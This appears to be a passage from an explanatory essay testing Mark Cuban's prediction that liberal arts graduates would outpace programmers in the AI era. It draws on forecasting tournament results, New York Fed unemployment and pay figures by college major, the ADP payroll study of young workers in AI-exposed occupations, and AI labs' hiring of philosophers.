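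Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than nine times in ten. The result was a statistical tie, which does not prove that the teams were equal.

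The professionals did better in some of the other comparisons. Four of them individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so the choice of AI matters a great deal. But Cuban was predicting demand for ordinary liberal arts graduates, not professional forecasters. If the best bots can tie with professionals, most philosophy graduates would presumably lose to them.

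### What is left for people

Cuban's defenders can still fairly reply that entrants in a forecasting contest are given the questions. In an organization, somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking, what the goals are, and who takes the blame if something goes wrong.

The evidence on choosing questions is mixed. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it, but when they were still exploring directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. AI has also become good at planning research. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 030* that the leading models now design experiments better than a group of 24 human experts on a benchmark called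 TasteVal, and that the models' scores roughly tripled in less than a year.

AI does not yet do whole research jobs well. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphics and short research articles, to test whether they could replace its staff. "The verdict: not yet," wrote Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The test was small and covered only one organization, but its tasks were closer to a real job than a forecasting question is.

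AI also creates work for people who can check it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verifying AI output. This supports Cuban's view that machines would leave people with more to evaluate. But much of the critical thinking this requires seems to go to people who already know the subject, which gives less support to his view about who would do it. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on the AI's answers more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise, and at Google, engineers approve the code.

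Weighing aims is different because no benchmark can measure it. An AI can estimate the chance that closing a factory will save a company, but a better estimate does not determine whether saving it justifies the effect on the town. AI can argue about that too, sometimes well. People keep the decision mainly because they have the authority to make it and others can hold them responsible, so they would keep it even if the AI reasoned better.

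Cuban's third premise is therefore true of responsibility and partly true of choosing questions and checking answers. It is mostly false of analysis and argument, where he expected liberal arts graduates to have the advantage. Responsibility may not create many jobs for them either, since one manager can be responsible for a great deal of AI work, and that manager could just as easily have studied engineering.

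## Is a liberal arts degree now worth more than a programming degree?

The answer depends on what "worth more" means. Young philosophy graduates in the United States are less likely to be unemployed than young computer science graduates, which seems to support Cuban's prediction. But computer science graduates earn much more and are far less likely to end up in jobs that don't need a degree.

The standard figures come from the New York Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, which publishes a table of outcomes by college major every February. The current table uses a Census Bureau survey from 2024. Its unemployment and underemployment rates cover graduates aged 22 to 27. Underemployment is the share of graduates working in jobs that don't normally require a degree. The Fed counts a job as requiring a degree if at least half the people doing it say it does. Techstrong.it reports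 the early-career figures below, and the mid-career pay, for ages 35 to 45, comes from Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Highest and Lowest Paying College Majors*.

| Major | Unemployed | Underemployed | Median early-career pay | Median mid-career pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 | $120,000 |
| Computer engineering | 7.8% | 15.8% | $90,000 | $131,000 |
| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 | $75,000 to $100,000 |
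| All majors | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 | |

Philosophy's mid-career pay is given as a range because Poets&Quants for Undergrads lists only the 20 best-paid and 20 worst-paid majors. Philosophy, English and accounting are in neither list, so their mid-career pay falls between $75,000 and $100,000. This is slightly surprising for accounting, the career Cuban said he would not want. For English, *These Are the College Majors With the Lowest Unemployment Rates* (Shibu, 2025) reports early-career pay of about $45,000 and unemployment of around 4.6 percent in the 2023 data shown in the previous table.

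Philosophy's unemployment rate is lower than computer science's but still higher than the average for all majors. To see whether the lower rate makes up for the lower pay, multiply the share of graduates who have jobs by the median pay:

- Computer science: 0.930 × $87,000 = about $80,900
- Computer engineering: 0.922 × $90,000 = about $83,000
- Philosophy: 0.949 × $52,000 = about $49,300

Taking unemployment into account narrows computer science's pay lead over philosophy from $35,000 to about $31,600. Unemployment among computer science graduates would have to reach about 43 percent to eliminate that lead. The calculation is rough because the pay figures exclude part-time workers and people with graduate degrees, while the unemployment rates include people with graduate degrees, but the gap is far too large for these differences to close it.

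The lead has also grown since 2023. In the 2023 data, computer science graduates earned $80,000 and had 6.1 percent unemployment, while philosophy graduates earned $48,000 and had 3.2 percent. The same multiplication gives computer science a lead of about $28,700 for that year. The lead then grew by about $2,900 in a year when AI was getting better at programming, although part of that growth is inflation.

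### Small samples and graduate school

The unemployment rate for philosophy majors varies a lot. It was 9.1 percent in the Fed's February 2023 release, the second-worst of any major, according to Money, but 3.2 percent in the 2023 data and 5.1 percent in the 2024 data. Cuban's prediction would have seemed to be going badly in early 2023 but well two years later.

Some of this is probably chance. NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?* counts almost a quarter of a million young four-year graduates in the Census survey from 2009 to 2024, or roughly 15,000 a year across all majors. If 150 of the graduates surveyed in a year had studied philosophy, three of them losing their jobs would raise philosophy's unemployment rate by two points, which is about its current advantage over computer science.

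Graduate school affects the comparison in two ways. The Fed's unemployment rates leave out anyone still enrolled, so a philosophy graduate who can't find work and goes to law school does not count as unemployed. Shibu reports that 58 percent of philosophy majors get a graduate degree, against 32 percent in computer science, so this exclusion probably lowers philosophy's unemployment rate more. However, the pay figures cover only people who stopped at a bachelor's degree, which leaves out most philosophy majors, including all those who became lawyers or professors. Including them would probably raise the pay figure for philosophy, though part of the increase would come from the second degree.

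The unemployment rates also depend on which jobs graduates are willing to take. VnExpress' *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate* reports a suggestion by Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, that computer science graduates may keep looking because a technology job is worth waiting for. In Hyperallergic's *Are Art History Majors More In Demand Than Computer Scientists?*, an economist at Indeed asked whether art history graduates were finding work in the arts or just accepting "a retail job or whatever comes their way". The table fits this explanation, as around three-quarters of young computer science graduates have a job that normally requires a degree, compared with about half of philosophy graduates.

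### Later careers and other subjects

Defenders of the liberal arts often say that their graduates catch up later, and the Fed's figures partly support them. Computer science pays 67 percent more than philosophy at the start, but between 20 and 60 percent more by mid-career, depending on where philosophy's pay falls in its range. NOTUS describes a similar pattern in some vocational fields, such as nursing, where graduates start ahead but their pay levels off and others pass them. In dollars, though, computer science's lead over philosophy may not shrink, since it starts at $35,000 and is between $20,000 and $45,000 by mid-career. People aged 35 to 45 in 2024 mostly left college before 2014, so their pay is weak evidence about how AI will affect the careers of people graduating now.

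The answer also depends on the liberal arts subject. Graduates in foreign languages, which Cuban also named, had 7.8 percent unemployment in the February 2023 release, and Allwork.Space's *These Top-Paying College Majors Are Leaving 2025 Graduates Jobless* (2025) put unemployment among anthropology graduates at 9.4 percent, the highest on the 2025 list. Economics does much better, with mid-career pay of $115,000, close to computer science. Wally Boston's *Earnings, Underemployment, and Unemployment Rates for Recent College Graduates* ranked 73 majors by combining five of the Fed's measures, and economics came 15th, the only traditional liberal arts subject in the top 15. Boston's method penalizes philosophy by marking majors down for sending many students to graduate school, but it would need a large change to put philosophy above computer science.

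The best evidence for Cuban's view is how demand is changing. Daily Nous' *Philosophy Majors' Job Prospects and the Spread of AI Technology* (2026) summarizes The Economist's findings from National Association of Colleges and Employers surveys, which ask new graduates whether they are working, unemployed or still studying. Employment among philosophy graduates rose by about 4 percent from 2022 to 2024, while it fell by 7 to 14 percent in fields such as computer science, communications and electrical engineering. In the fields most exposed to AI, the full-time employment rate had been stable but dropped from nearly 70 percent to 55 percent in the three years after ChatGPT came out.

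Cuban predicted that demand for liberal arts majors would overtake demand for programmers, but these are changes rather than levels, and one major can gain on another for years and still be behind. The fall in communications also suggests that the difference between majors depends on how much of the work AI can do, rather than whether the subject is technical. Still, if the trend continued for long enough, it would produce roughly what Cuban described.

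### Is programming losing its value?

Cuban's second premise was that programming skill would lose market value once AI could program. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP, provides the best-known evidence. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes at each firm. According to Sivan's summary of that version of the paper, the number of software developers in this age group fell 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025.

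In August 2026 the researchers extended the study to June of that year. For the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The same calculation gave 15 percent a year earlier. (The original 13 percent came from a different method, so it would be wrong to say that the gap grew from 13 to 19.)

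Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines were in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks. The researchers still list software development among the occupations with declines for young workers.

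Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. After ChatGPT appeared, young software developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, though the difference has since shrunk. Part of that growth may not reflect raises, because average pay also goes up when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid beginners. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in technology. Still, beginners who do get hired are well paid. Employers expected to pay 2026 computer science graduates an average of $81,535 to start, according to AcademicJobs' *Top Earning College Majors US 2026*.

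### Was it AI?

CBS News attributes the scarcity of jobs for computing graduates to technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this explanation by removing computer occupations from the data, and then technology firms, and find that the gap for young workers hardly changes. This is good evidence that over-hiring doesn't explain their whole result, but it doesn't help much in judging Cuban's prediction. Young people's losses in customer service don't tell us why they are also losing ground in programming, and over-hiring could still explain much of the fall in developer employment.

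The trouble for programmers also seems to have started before AI could do much of their work. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Morris, writing for Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, puts unemployment among early-career computer science majors at 7.2 percent in 2021–23, slightly above the Fed's figure for 2024. AI coding agents cannot have affected that period, though the pandemic affected its start.

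Interest rates are another possible cause, because they started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. The researchers found a gap of 17.9 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, which narrowed only to 17.8 after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They admit that their measure of sensitivity, which uses data from before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods and may not suit office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

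Techstrong.it cites an estimate by New York Fed economists that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates. This could matter a lot for programmers, who can easily work from home. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that adjusting for remote work reduces their gap only from about 18 points to 15. The two results measure different things, so both could be true.

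Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made the biggest difference, cutting the gap by half, to about 9 points. The researchers think this could mean that something else has hurt educated young workers, or that AI is best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Either explanation is discouraging for liberal arts graduates, because employment fell across the occupations where most workers have degrees, and the declines differed fairly little by AI exposure.

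The size of the effect is also uncertain outside ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 in the national Census survey. However, the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, which employ many programmers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* reports that researchers cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

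So premise 2 is only partly true of beginners, because fewer of them can get programming jobs but those who do are still paid well. Students seem to have noticed, since Morris reports evidence that enrollment in computer science is declining and that some students are majoring in AI instead. If that continues, unemployment among computer science graduates could fall again because there are fewer of them, even if employers want no more programmers than they do now.

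### Do employers want what the liberal arts teach?

Techstrong.it makes a good case for Cuban's fourth premise. It argues that when philosophy students define terms and look for hidden premises, they are practicing the work that AI leaves to people, such as specifying exactly what to build. But employers don't seem to act on this very often. Among young philosophy graduates, 47 percent are in jobs that don't need a degree, more than the average for all majors, which would be odd if employers generally believed that philosophy prepared people for such work.

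One possible reason comes from the payroll study, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and mentoring. Young workers did worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers did better in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern for young workers mostly disappears after adjusting for education, so it is only suggestive. But if the explanation is right, AI benefits people with years of experience, and new graduates have little experience whether they studied philosophy or programming.

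AI companies are the best counterexample. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) lists four philosophers at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and others at Google DeepMind. Askell and Carlsmith helped write Claude's Constitution, an 84-page description of the values Anthropic wants its models to have. Some companies make offers to philosophy students before they graduate, according to University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Economist. These companies are paying for philosophical training itself, as premise 4 requires.

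But it is a small and unusual market. The philosophers at a company are few enough to list by name, and many of those listed have far more training than a bachelor's degree. Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sees "a big risk of ethics-washing", meaning that companies may hire philosophers partly to look responsible. Moneywise's *Don't learn to code! AI will take your job*, which quotes him, also warns that the openings may be gone by the time someone starting a philosophy degree now finishes it.

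Other employers have also praised the humanities, though they may not hire many humanities graduates. Shibu quotes Robert Goldstein, chief operating officer of the investment company BlackRock, as saying in 2024 that the company needed "people who majored in history or English". Marco Argenti, chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, suggested that engineers might study philosophy as well as computer science. His suggestion fits the pay figures more easily than Cuban's prediction, because he treats philosophy as an addition to technical training rather than a replacement.

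### How universities used the prediction

The philosophy departments at UC San Diego and SMU reposted Cuban's prediction in 2018, and departments still share newer endorsements. In June 2026, the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, then linked to York's postgraduate courses. An endorsement from outside the field is more persuasive than one from a philosophy professor, but it is still advertising, and York's post includes no figures for its graduates' earnings.

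Endorsements have not protected philosophy from cuts. The University of Dundee proposed closing its philosophy program in 2026, while AI companies were hiring philosophers. Keohane, in *The AI era is exactly the wrong time*, objected that those jobs were raising the ceiling on what a philosophy degree could lead to. He teaches philosophy at Dundee, so he had a stake in the decision, but "ceiling" is a fair word, because a few graduates can now get very good jobs. Those jobs are little evidence of how the typical graduate will do. He was also careful about what philosophy could do for AI. When The Irish Times asked him in August whether it could make AI ethical, he replied that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it", according to the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026).

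Cuban's advice to young people has moved toward AI and away from any particular degree. At SXSW in 2025, he said that if he were starting out he would spend "every waking minute" learning about AI, which is close to what he told the audience in Austin in 2017.
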